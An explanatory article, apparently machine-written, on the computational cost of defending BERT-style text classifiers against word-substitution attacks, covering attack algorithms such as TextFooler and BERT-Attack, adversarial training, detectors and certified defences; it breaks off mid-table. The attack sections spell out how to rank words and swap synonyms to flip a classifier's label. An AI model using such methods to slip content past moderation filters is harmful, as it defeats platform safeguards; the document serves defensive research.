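# The computational cost of defending text classifiers against word-substitution attacks

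## Word-substitution attacks and how the cost of a defence is measured

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing a label, such as spam or not spam, praise or complaint, sport or politics. Online platforms use these programs to filter abusive comments and sort reviews and news. *Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists Google, Facebook and Amazon among the companies that moderate text this way. A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong label, while a human reader would still give the right one. Researchers have proposed many defences, most of which need extra computation during training, each time the model classifies a text, or both.

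Much of the research concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, a kind of neural network that processes text in layers. It splits the text into words or pieces of words and represents each piece by a vector of numbers called an embedding. In every layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information from the rest of the text into each vector, so "bank" beside "river" gets a different vector from "bank" beside "loan". A final step turns the result into one probability per label. The label with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

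BERT gains its general knowledge of English by predicting hidden words in a very large body of text. To turn it into a classifier, engineers add a classification layer and train the whole network a little further on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. This second stage is called fine-tuning. The undefended model is one given only ordinary fine-tuning, and it serves as the baseline for both accuracy and computational cost.

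### An attack on one news item

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A BERT model that sorts news into four topics receives a 17-word item about an e-mail scam, in which Wiltshire Police warns about phishing "after its fraud squad chief was targeted". The model correctly labels the item science and technology, with a confidence of 0.97. The attack then replaces "fraud" with "hoax", "squad" with "battalion", and "chief" with "leiter", which is German for leader. It leaves the other words unchanged, including "e-mail scam" and "phishing", from which a person would guess the topic. The model now labels the item world news, with a confidence of 0.54.

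"Hoax battalion leiter" is not good English, and a careful reader would stumble over it but would hardly think the topic had changed. Some substitutions are much harder to spot. Sabir and colleagues give a restaurant review in which changing "excellent" to "first-class" flips BERT's label from positive to negative. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) changes "nuclear" to "atomic" in a report from Seoul. An older kind of network, which reads text character by character, classified the original as science and technology with 74% confidence and the altered version as world news with 87% confidence.

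### The attack loop

The attacker in these experiments usually has no access to the model's internals. He can send the model a text and read the label and confidences it returns, and each such request is called a query. He must find which words to replace, and what to replace them with, without trying every combination, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

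The standard solution is a greedy search, and the best-known version is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It starts by ranking the words. The program deletes one word at a time, queries the model with what is left, and computes

importance of a word = confidence in the correct label with the word − confidence without it.

If deleting a word already changes the label, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label to that word's score. It drops function words such as "the" from the ranking and then works down the list. For each word, it collects up to 50 synonyms, which are the words with the nearest embeddings. It discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model. It then queries the classifier with each remaining synonym in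 place of the word. If any produce a wrong label, the attack has succeeded, and the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that most lowers confidence in the correct label and moves to the next word.

For the 17-word police item, ranking would take 18 queries, one for the original and one for each deletion. Each word the program then tries to replace takes up to 50 more, so an attack that succeeds after trying three words needs at most 168 queries.

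Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 80.8% of news items correctly, compared with 12.5% when they used the ranking.

Three other attacks appear again and again in tests of defences, and they differ from TextFooler mainly in how they rank words and where the replacements come from:

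- PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database, and can also swap a name for another name of the same type. It finds the most damaging replacement for every word before it changes anything. It then orders the words by that damage, weighted by how much confidence falls when the word is blanked out.
- TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) describe in *TextBugger*, first looks for the sentences that matter most and then for the words within them. It tries four kinds of misspelling ("fo0lish" for "foolish") as well as near-neighbour words, so it is only partly a word-substitution attack.
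- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, masks words to rank them, where TextFooler deletes them. It gets its replacements from a second copy of BERT, which proposes words that fit the context. One run of that copy yields candidates for the whole text, apart from rare words that BERT splits into pieces.

BERT-Attack's shortcut saves queries and time. On long film reviews, it needed 454 queries per text and took 16 seconds, compared with 1,134 queries and 42 seconds for TextFooler. However, the replacements can be odd. In one published example, "I highly recommend it" becomes "I inordinately recommend it", and the label changes from positive to negative.

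The altered texts mostly keep their meaning, but the exceptions matter for every robustness score. Human judges gave TextFooler's altered film-review sentences the same label as the originals in 92% of cases, and in 85% of cases for a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. BERT-Attack did worse on a task of that second kind, where the judges' accuracy fell from 90% on the original texts to 70% on the altered ones. Some of what the papers count as a model's mistake is therefore a real change in what the text means.

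### Measures of robustness

Four numbers describe how well a classifier stands up to an attack. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, report all four for an undefended BERT on news topics:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Here it was 94.5%.
- Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to alter them. Against TextFooler it was 19.1%.
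- Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attack works. Attackers normally skip texts that the model gets wrong anyway, so the rate is (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) ÷ clean accuracy, or about 80% in this case.
- Number of queries is the average the attacker spends per text, here 317. A higher number means a slower and more conspicuous attack.

Some papers use a fifth measure, the average performance drop rate. In the sentiment results of *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), this is the attack success rate averaged over three attacks. Query counts need more care, because an average can leave out the queries used in failed attacks. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) averages over successful attacks only.

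Accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Li, Xu and their co-authors allowed at most 50 synonyms per word and required a high similarity to the original text. They let the attacker change no more than 30% of the words in a news item, or 10% in a long film review, and capped the queries at 50 times the number of words. Under those rules TextFooler was the stronger attack, reducing BERT's accuracy to 19.1%, compared with 27.2% for BERT-Attack. In the original BERT-Attack experiments, which had looser rules, BERT-Attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 10.6%, compared with 12.5% for TextFooler. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the rules used to produce it. Every such score is also an upper limit, because an adaptive attack, which is designed to get around a known defence, may reduce accuracy further than any off-the-shelf program.

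Detectors, which flag suspicious texts, need their own measures, and Zhu and colleagues use three. The first is the share of altered texts that the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts. The second is the F1 score, which combines the share of altered texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The third is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one.

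### The recurring datasets

Attacks and several defences take more computation on longer texts, so the choice of dataset affects every timing. The figures below come from Jin and colleagues' attacks on an undefended BERT.

| Dataset | Task | Average words | TextFooler queries per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR | single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 20 | 166 |
| AG News | short news items, four topics | 43 | 357 |
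| Yelp | customer reviews, positive or negative | 152 | 827 |
| IMDB | full film reviews, positive or negative | 215 | 1,134 |

AG News, which has short texts, and IMDB, which has long ones, are the usual pair of datasets. Their average lengths vary a little with the sample and how words are counted. In the 2021 benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, texts average 44 words in AG News and 208 in IMDB. Ren and colleagues list 278.6 words for AG News, but this looks like a count of characters. SST-2 and MRPC are smaller and also often used. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences, much like MR, and MRPC consists of pairs of newswire sentences that may or may not paraphrase each other.

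### Four families of defence

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to training, either texts with substituted words or slightly shifted embeddings, so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Regularisation changes the training objective, for example to discourage overconfidence, without generating altered inputs. Detection and repair leaves the classifier unchanged and checks each incoming text for signs of tampering, sometimes undoing suspicious changes before classification. Certificates are mathematical proofs that no allowed substitution can change the label the classifier gives a text.

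### Measures of cost

The basic unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of a text through the network to get an output. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, so one ordinary training step on one text is equivalent to three forward passes. The count does not depend on the hardware, but it leaves out work done outside the network, such as looking up synonyms.

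Most experimenters report time instead, usually as a run-time multiplier, which is the time with the defence divided by the time without it. Training and prediction need separate multipliers. Wang and colleagues timed several defences for BERT on MRPC, using one graphics card. PGD, a form of adversarial training, made training 3.3 times as long and left prediction time unchanged. DNE, which combines the model's answers for several altered versions of a text, took 2.5 times as long to train and 3 times as long to predict. PGD therefore adds time only during training, while DNE also adds time for every text the deployed model classifies.

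Whether users would notice the wait depends on the delay per text, which a multiplier alone does not show. The undefended BERT in Zhu and colleagues' tests classified 2,444 news items in 8.9 seconds, or 3.6 milliseconds each. A defence that quadrupled this time would add 11 milliseconds per item, which no user would perceive, but a platform already running at full capacity would need four times as many machines.

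Memory is a separate constraint, and papers report it less often. BERT-base, the usual version, has 110 million parameters, which take up about 0.44 gigabytes at the standard four bytes each. The detector that Zhu and colleagues propose runs a second network of 335 million parameters beside the classifier, which adds roughly 1.3 gigabytes.

A defence may also need preparation time before training or deployment, for building synonym sets, generating altered texts and tuning thresholds. Comparisons can easily omit this time. Wang and colleagues left the pre-processing time of DNE and of another defence, SAFER, out of their timings to keep them comparable, so the multipliers for those two understate the total computing time. The omitted time can be substantial. At BERT-Attack's 16 seconds per film review, making one altered copy of each of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take more than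 four and a half days if the program processed them one after another.

### The age and size of the models

Most experiments on these defences use models of about BERT's size, partly because testing takes a lot of computation. Attacking 1,000 film reviews at 1,134 queries each takes more than a million forward passes, and comparing ten defences against three attacks takes thirty such runs. Wang and colleagues used only models below one billion parameters because they lacked the hardware for larger ones. They also used only attacks published by 2021, because the standard software library, TextAttack, supports few later ones. Zhu and colleagues, writing in 2026, still test on a fine-tuned BERT with attacks from 2019 and 2020.

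Results from before 2025 remain useful for seeing where the computational cost of a defence comes from, but the models are small by present standards, and neither their accuracy nor their timings carry over directly to current systems. Newer models are still vulnerable to these attacks. Belde and colleagues ran the plain word-by-word search against classifiers built on several models, including DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the much larger Llama 3. On IMDB, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against DistilBERT, with 425 queries on average, and 98% against Llama 3, with 430.

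## Why protection needs extra computation: counting the passes

A defender has to get every altered text labelled correctly, because an attacker needs only one to be mislabelled. Most of the computation needed for defence comes from this difference, and counting forward passes gives a fair estimate of that computation without running timing tests.

### Variants and queries

Suppose each of the L words in a text has K allowed synonyms. Each position then has K + 1 options, because the original word may also stay, so the text has (K + 1)^L variants, counting the original. With the 50 synonyms and average text lengths of the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, that gives

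- 51^44, or about 1.4 × 10^75 variants, for a news item;
- 51^208, or about 1.5 × 10^355 variants, for a film review.

Both figures are too high for a realistic attack, since few words have 50 good synonyms and the benchmark also limited how many words could change. Limiting the changes doesn't help the defender much, because the news item still has about 6 × 10^32 variants with at most 13 words changed (30%), and the review has about 3.5 × 10^61 with at most 20 changed (10%). *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used far smaller synonym sets, starting from at most eight neighbours per word and dropping those that made the text implausible. Its IMDB reviews still had a median of 10^31 variants and a maximum of 10^271.

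A greedy attacker tries at most K synonyms at each of L positions, so he tests almost none of these variants. For K = 50, that is at most 2,200 queries for the 44-word news item and 10,400 for the 208-word review, plus one query per word for the initial ranking. He usually stops much sooner. Against the undefended BERT in the same benchmark, TextFooler averaged 317 queries on news and 488 on reviews. Going from 44 words to 208 multiplies the attacker's maximum by 4.7 and the number of variants by about 10^280.

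The number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to the text's length only because the attacker ranks the words once, at the start. A greedy search without a ranking tries every remaining word again after each replacement, so its queries grow with the square of the length, as *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) confirmed by experiment. The ranked searches kept more than 60% of the success rate of the more thorough methods, with far fewer queries. Particle swarm optimisation needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts as candidates, but its success rate was only 1.2% higher.

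### Finding one attack, or ruling out all of them

An attack exists if the model's answer f(x′) differs from the correct label y for some variant x′. The text is safe if f(x′) = y for every x′. Checking whether a given variant is a successful attack takes one forward pass, but checking safety by brute force takes one pass per variant.

Brute force is feasible if very few words may change. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that for a fixed number of substitutions r, the number of variants grows only as a power of the text's length. It is roughly (L × K)^r, where L is the number of words and K is the number of synonyms per word. For a 44-word item with 50 synonyms per word, one substitution gives 2,200 variants. Two give 2.4 million, which would take about two and a half hours at BERT's 3.6 milliseconds per item. Three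 give 1.7 billion, which would take about 70 days. Brute force is therefore impractical under the benchmark's rules, which allow thirteen substitutions.

Training a robust model is harder still, because the defender must find parameters θ that make the model classify every x′ correctly. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. They also prove that finding parameters that make a network robust, even on a single input, is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. By a standard conjecture, the hardest problems in that class would stay hard even for someone who could solve NP problems instantly.

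This is a worst-case result. The proof builds networks that compute arbitrary logical formulas, whether or not training would produce them. It also deals with small numerical changes to an input instead of synonyms, so it gives no multiplier for BERT. Marro and Lombardi argue that the "for every" in the defender's problem matters in practice too, and they cite many published defences that later attacks broke.

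The result covers only defences that do all their work in training. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence that works at prediction time, running an attack on each input to check whether a small change could alter the label. If that attack is exact, running the defence is NP-hard and evading it with a larger change is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so the attacker has the harder problem. But the defender has to repeat the search for every prediction.

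Training on random substitutions would avoid the search, but it would seldom include harmful variants, because they are rare. Yang, Huang and colleagues fooled BERT on more than 89% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average, yet for more than 90% of reviews, a random set of substitutions had less than a one-in-ten chance of doing any damage.

### Passes during training

In its most common form, adversarial training tries to solve

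min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(f_θ(v(x) + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training text with correct label y, v(x) is its embeddings, and δ is a shift in those embeddings of size at most ε. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst shift for the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on that worst case. For actual word substitutions, the maximum runs over the variants x′ instead of over δ. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, identify the inner maximum as the computationally demanding part. Nobody can compute it exactly for a model like BERT, so every method approximates it, and the amount of computation depends on the approximation used.

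The direct approach is to search for harmful word substitutions by running an attack on the training texts, then train on both the original and the altered text. If a defender attacks every news item in every epoch (one run through the training data), at TextFooler's average of 317 queries, each item takes 3 + 317 + 3 = 323 forward passes, about 108 times the 3 of ordinary training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, generate altered texts for only 20% of the training set in each epoch, which would lower the multiplier to about 22 on the same assumptions.

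Ranking the words can also take fewer passes. Deleting each word of a 208-word review in turn takes 208 forward passes. Yoo and Qi instead compute how strongly the loss responds to each word's embedding, which takes the equivalent of three forward passes for a review of any length. Using this ranking in TextFooler cut the time for attacking 1,000 film reviews from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. The attack became only about twice as fast, even though the ranking improved by a factor of about seventy, because the attack still has to try synonyms and compare sentences.

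**Searching over embeddings.** The approach that needs less computation shifts the embeddings directly and never produces a readable text. In each ascent step, the program runs a forward pass on the text, runs a backward pass to find which small shift would raise the loss fastest, and moves the embeddings that way. After t ascent steps, it runs one more forward and backward pass, at the shifted point, to update the model. Ordinary training needs only one forward–backward pair, so the training multiplier is t + 1. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this count for PGD, the standard algorithm of this kind.

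The extra pair is avoidable because a backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also produce the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no additional computation. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages the parameter gradients from all t steps and makes a single update at the end, which takes t pairs. With the five ascent steps that Wang and Lin use, PGD should therefore take 6 times as much computation as ordinary training, and FreeLB 5 times. Li and colleagues ran their own version of FreeLB with 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, for multipliers of 30 and 10.

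Some methods go lower still:

- Shafahi and colleagues update the model at every ascent step. They go over each batch of examples several times in a row and cut the number of epochs to match, so the multiplier stays near 1. On a set of small images, this took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD.
- Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, take a single ascent step, for a multiplier of 2. They found that the shifts for a given text point mostly the same way from one epoch to the next, so they also tried computing a new shift only every I epochs and reusing it in between. That costs 1 + 1/I, or 1.25 if I = 4.

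Repeated passes can deter people from using a method even when they multiply computation by less than ten. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry on logical reasoning, not word-substitution attacks. The team used FreeLB on a base-sized model but dropped it when moving to a larger one because of the repeated passes. A penalty for inconsistent answers, which needed less computation, had scored exactly the same on the base model.

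Many regularisation methods change only the loss and add no passes, so their multiplier is close to 1, but tuning them can use up the compute saved. Wang and Lin tried five strengths of label smoothing, which trains the model towards less than full confidence in the correct label. The five training runs this requires take about as much compute as one run of FreeLB with five ascent steps. FreeLB also has settings to tune if the defender doesn't accept the defaults.

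### Passes at each prediction

After adversarial training, a prediction usually still takes one forward pass. Other defences do their work when a text arrives.

Randomized smoothing classifies C randomly altered copies of the text and combines the answers, which takes C passes. Li and colleagues used 100 copies for news and 16 for film reviews in their benchmark. A mathematical guarantee can require many more.

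The number of passes a detector needs depends on how it looks for suspicious words. Zhu and colleagues compare their detector, RTD-Guard, with two that query the classifier heavily. WDR deletes each word in turn and records how the classifier's confidence changes, so it needs about L passes for a text of L words. VoteTRANS tries T replacements for each word, so it needs about L × T. RTD-Guard runs the text once through a second network that scores how out of place each word looks. It then masks the five most suspicious words together and queries the classifier twice, with and without the masks. The second network has three times as many parameters as BERT-base, so its one pass takes roughly as much computation as three BERT-base passes, and the total is equivalent to about five for a text of any length.

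Certifying a text doesn't require checking every variant either. Jia and colleagues work through the network layer by layer, computing lower and upper limits for every number inside it that are wide enough to cover all the allowed synonyms. This takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, even for a review with 10^31 variants. However, the limits may be too loose to certify a text that is actually safe.

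| Work done at prediction | Forward passes | News item, 44 words | Film review, 208 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (undefended, or defended only in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random copies, with the benchmark's settings | C | 100 | 16 |
| Delete each word in turn | L + 1 | 45 | 209 |
| Try 50 synonyms for each word | 50 × L + 1 | 2,201 | 10,401 |
| Score all words once, mask, query again | constant | about 5 | about 5 |
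| Carry limits through the network | constant | about 2 | about 2 |

The work for the word-by-word methods grows faster than the pass counts in the table, because each pass also takes longer on a longer text. A detector that deletes each word in turn needs 4.6 times as many passes for the review as for the news item, and each pass handles 4.7 times as many words. The total work is therefore about 22 times as large, or more, because the computation for self-attention grows faster than the length of the text.

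The defence also multiplies the computation needed to answer an attacker's queries. TextFooler averaged 350 queries per news item against SAFER, a smoothing defence in the same benchmark. At 100 copies per query, one attempted attack makes the service run 35,000 forward passes.

### Adding training and prediction together

The whole extra cost of a defence is

(training multiplier − 1) × training cost + (prediction multiplier − 1) × cost per text × number of texts.

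Fine-tuning a classifier on 100,000 texts for four epochs takes 1.2 million forward passes, at three per text per epoch. PGD's measured multiplier of 3.3, from timings by Wang and colleagues, adds 2.3 × 1.2 million = 2.76 million. A second defence might add nothing to training but double the computation for each prediction. If the service handles a million texts a day, this defence adds a million passes a day, which exceeds PGD's added total before the end of the third day and reaches 365 million after a year. With 100 random copies per text, the added passes would exceed PGD's after 40 minutes.

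For a busy service, even a computationally heavy training method adds far less computation over time than a modest increase per prediction. This conclusion depends heavily on traffic, and also on how often the model is retrained. A small forum that classifies 1,000 texts a day would need more than seven years to reach the same crossover. If a platform retrains its filter every day, it runs PGD's 2.76 million passes daily, and doubling the computation at prediction would take less even at a million texts a day.

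### Passes and seconds

The example used PGD's measured multiplier because the count for five ascent steps, 6, is much higher. With a multiplier of 6, PGD would add 6 million passes, and the crossover would come after six days. For FreeLB, the count is 5, but Wang and colleagues measured 2.6. Two things probably contribute to the gap between the counts and the measurements. Some work, such as loading data and updating the parameters, happens once per update regardless of the number of ascent steps. An ascent step can also skip the parameter gradients, which make up about half of a backward pass. The measurement was closer to the count in the image experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, where seven-step PGD took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, compared with a count of 8.

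For detectors, the agreement between pass counts and measured times ranges from excellent to poor. In the timings by Zhu and colleagues on news items, WDR took 43 times as long as the bare classifier, close to its pass count of 45. GradMask, which uses gradients to pick out words and then masks them, needs one forward–backward pair and one more forward pass, equivalent to four forward passes. It took 19 times as long as the bare classifier, probably because of the implementation more than the method.

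Batching, which means running many texts through the network together, can shorten the delay without reducing the amount of computation. The copies in randomized smoothing don't depend on each other, so a graphics card with spare capacity can process all 100 at once and return an answer in much less than 100 times the usual delay. Batching doesn't shorten the delay if the card is already full. Ascent steps have to run in sequence because each one starts from the result of the last. Memory also limits what a card can run at once. The sentence-comparison model in TextFooler can take up to 9 gigabytes, and Yoo and Qi could not attack and train on the same card at once, so they generate the altered texts before each epoch.

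More passes do not always make a model more robust. Li and colleagues varied the number of ascent steps in two methods, with no cap on the size of the shift. Accuracy under attack rose until 10 steps for their version of PGD and 30 for their version of FreeLB, then fell. Clean accuracy peaked earlier, at five steps. They suggest that after too many steps the shifted embeddings no longer resemble the original text, so the model trains on inputs unlike any it will have to classify.

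## Defences with mathematical guarantees and what the proofs cost

A certificate holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the proof's assumptions are met, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search program found nothing. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. This is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, because some safe texts get no certificate. Many researchers also report a certified radius, the number of changed words that the proof covers.

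There are two main ways to certify that word substitutions cannot change a prediction. The first calculates how far the network's internal values can shift when words change. This takes little computation at prediction time, but it has worked mainly on small networks. The second, randomized smoothing, takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text and shows statistically that changing a few words cannot overturn the result. It works on any classifier, however large, but needs hundreds or thousands of forward passes per text.

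### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method that Jia and colleagues used, starts by drawing a box around each word. If the first number in the embedding is 0.2 for "good", 0.5 for "great" and 0.3 for "fine", the box runs from 0.2 to 0.5 in that coordinate, and the program does the same for every other coordinate. It stores each box as a centre c and a half-width r. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b turns these into

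new centre = W c + b,  new half-width = |W| r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. Ordinary prediction needs one such multiplication and the bounds need two, which is why a certificate takes about two forward passes. The program certifies the text if the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues published the same idea in 2019, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, and applied it to changed characters as well as synonyms.

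The boxes contain every possible value but are often wider than necessary, because they don't track how one number depends on another. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, one layer makes two copies of it, and the next subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. The layer after that starts from this range and usually widens it further.

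Transformers make this much worse. Self-attention lets one uncertain word widen the boxes for the whole text in the first layer. It also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas a simple layer multiplies them only by fixed weights. Each block then adds its input to its output, and interval arithmetic again treats two related quantities as unrelated. Even if each layer only doubled the widths, BERT-base's twelve layers would multiply them by 4,096, and the final ranges would probably be too wide to certify anything.

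Training can partly make up for loose bounds. Both groups trained their networks on the worst case that the bounds allow, which favours weights that keep the boxes small. This training lowers clean accuracy. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compared it with ordinary training on two older kinds of network: a CNN, which slides filters over short runs of words, and an LSTM, which reads the words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. On IMDB, clean accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.7% for the CNN and from 89.1% to 77.6% for the LSTM. On a ten-topic dataset of questions from Yahoo! Answers, the LSTM dropped from 74.7% to 54.3%. But attacks lowered the accuracy of the interval-trained networks much less. On IMDB, PWWS reduced the CNN's accuracy to 75.9% with interval training, compared with 0.6% without a defence.

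### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud propose a different bound, which they call a growth bound matrix. Its entry M_ij is an upper limit on how fast output i can change as input number j changes, over all inputs in the range considered. If a substitution shifts input number j by δ_j, then

change in output i ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

If an output depends on two input numbers, with limits of 0.3 and 0.1, a synonym that shifts them by 0.2 and 0.5 can move that output by at most 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. If the scores of two labels both have this limit and differ by more than 0.22, the synonym cannot reverse their order. During training, the method adds the sum of the entries of M to the loss, so the model learns to respond less sharply to its input.

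The paper derives the matrix for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a newer design that reads a text in order, like an LSTM, but updates its memory by a simple linear rule. On IMDB, one epoch for the bidirectional LSTM took 25 seconds with growth bounds and 4 minutes 53 seconds with interval bounds. For the CNN, the times were 2 and 5 seconds. The gap on the LSTM is probably large because interval training has to compute intervals word by word through every review, while growth bounds describe the network itself and need no separate calculation for each text.

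It is less clear how much this method proves. Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bounds. Both figures match their LSTM's results under one attack, particle swarm optimisation, where interval training scored 67.6%. Another attack, PWWS, reduced the same growth-bound LSTM's accuracy to 76.8%. The 84.3% therefore measures accuracy against one particular attack, not certified accuracy. The LSTM formula also covers only a single step of the network, from one word to the next. Proving a guarantee for a whole review would require tracking the change through about two hundred steps.

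With a pre-trained BERT supplying the embeddings, the method kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews, compared with 10.3% for an undefended BERT. But the paper derives no bound for self-attention, so any guarantee covers only the layers after BERT. Changing one word alters BERT's vectors for the whole text, and the growth bounds do not limit how much.

In a follow-up, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the model's sensitivity itself changes. The limit on the output gains a quadratic term:

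change in output i ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

This version covers LSTMs and CNNs. For an LSTM step with 300 embedding numbers and a memory of size 100, M has 50,000 entries and the extra table T has 25 million, although symmetry would let a program skip nearly half of T's entries.

Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified robust accuracy on the Yahoo questions, 23.4 points above the first method. Subtracting 23.4 from 90.7 gives 67.3, which again matches a score under particle swarm optimisation, in this case that of the 2025 CNN. The 90.7% is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, where no model labelled more than 74.7% of the unaltered Yahoo questions correctly. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so either the newer models are far better at the task or the percentage is a share of something other than all test texts.

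### Votes over random copies

The proof behind randomized smoothing relies on a text and a slightly altered version of it producing mostly the same random copies. If the classifier labels 95% of one text's copies "sport", and the two sets of copies overlap almost completely, then "sport" must also win the vote for the other text.

SAFER, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), makes its copies by replacing every word with a random member of that word's synonym set, so the overlap depends on how many synonyms two words share. If an attacker changes three words and each replacement shares 80% of its synonyms with the original, the share of copies labelled "sport" can fall by at most 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, and a unanimous vote would survive. With four such words the limit is 0.59, and the proof fails. If every word has exactly the same synonym set as its synonyms, the overlap is complete and the attacker can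 change every word in the text without affecting the vote.

RanMASK, which Zeng, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no synonym sets. Each copy of the text keeps a few randomly chosen words and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. An altered word cannot affect a copy in which it is masked. The proof therefore covers any replacement, including an antonym or a nonsense word, but only up to a limited number of changed words. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of their AG News texts against any change of five words, and more than half of their SST-2 sentences against any change of two.

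### A worked certificate

Suppose a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and the attacker changes d. There are C(n, s) ways to choose which words to keep, and C(n − d, s) of them leave out all the altered words. The share of copies in which at least one altered word shows is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, give the condition for a certificate in a form that goes back to work on images by Levine and Feizi (2020):

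p − γΔ > 0.5.

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that a random copy gets the winning label. The correction factor γ, between 0 and 1, accounts for copies that keep their label even though an altered word is visible. Setting γ = 1 assumes that the attacker can change the label of every copy with a visible altered word, which is the worst case.

For a news item of 44 words with 4 kept per copy, the classifier sees only a sample of the copies, so p has to allow for sampling error. If all N copies in the sample agree, and the certificate may be wrong with probability at most 0.001, the standard statistical limit is p = 0.001^(1/N), which is 0.933 for 100 copies and 0.993 for 1,000. For five substitutions, Δ is 0.394, so p must exceed 0.894, and 100 copies are enough. For six, Δ is 0.456, so p must exceed 0.956, which takes between 100 and 1,000 copies. For seven, Δ is 0.513, so p would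 have to exceed 1.013, which is impossible for a probability however many copies are sampled.

| Substitutions covered | Copies needed if all agree |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 37 |
| 5 | 62 |
| 6 | 155 |
| 7 | impossible |

Votes are rarely unanimous in practice, which is the main reason for using thousands of copies. If 30 out of 1,000 copies disagree, p falls to about 0.95 and the certificate covers five substitutions instead of six.

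Beyond a few hundred copies, extra computation enlarges the certificate very little, and the number of words kept matters far more. With 1,000 unanimous copies, keeping two words instead of four raises the limit from 6 substitutions to 12, and keeping one raises it to 21. Keeping eight lowers it to 3, and keeping half the text leaves no certificate. But a classifier that sees only one random word of a news item will often get the topic wrong. A larger certificate therefore mostly means lower accuracy, while computation determines only how close a defender gets to the limit.

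### Shorter copies

Deleting words gives a similar proof to masking them but takes less computation, because the copies are shorter. A masked copy of a 200-word review still has 200 positions for the network to process. If the program deletes 90% of the words, about 20 remain. The proof for deletion covers attacks that insert or delete words as well as those that substitute them.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) compared methods of both kinds on RoBERTa, a model much like BERT. They used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to prove it. CERT-ED, their earlier method, deletes a fixed share of the words. AdaptDel raises the share for long texts, so that a copy of a long film review keeps about 23 words whatever the review's length. AdaptDel+ searches for the best number of words to keep at each length. The table gives their results on IMDB, with certified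 radii counted as zero for reviews that the model mislabels. Training times are epochs multiplied by time per epoch.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius, in words | Seconds to certify one review | Training, hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 93.5% | none | none | 2.2 |
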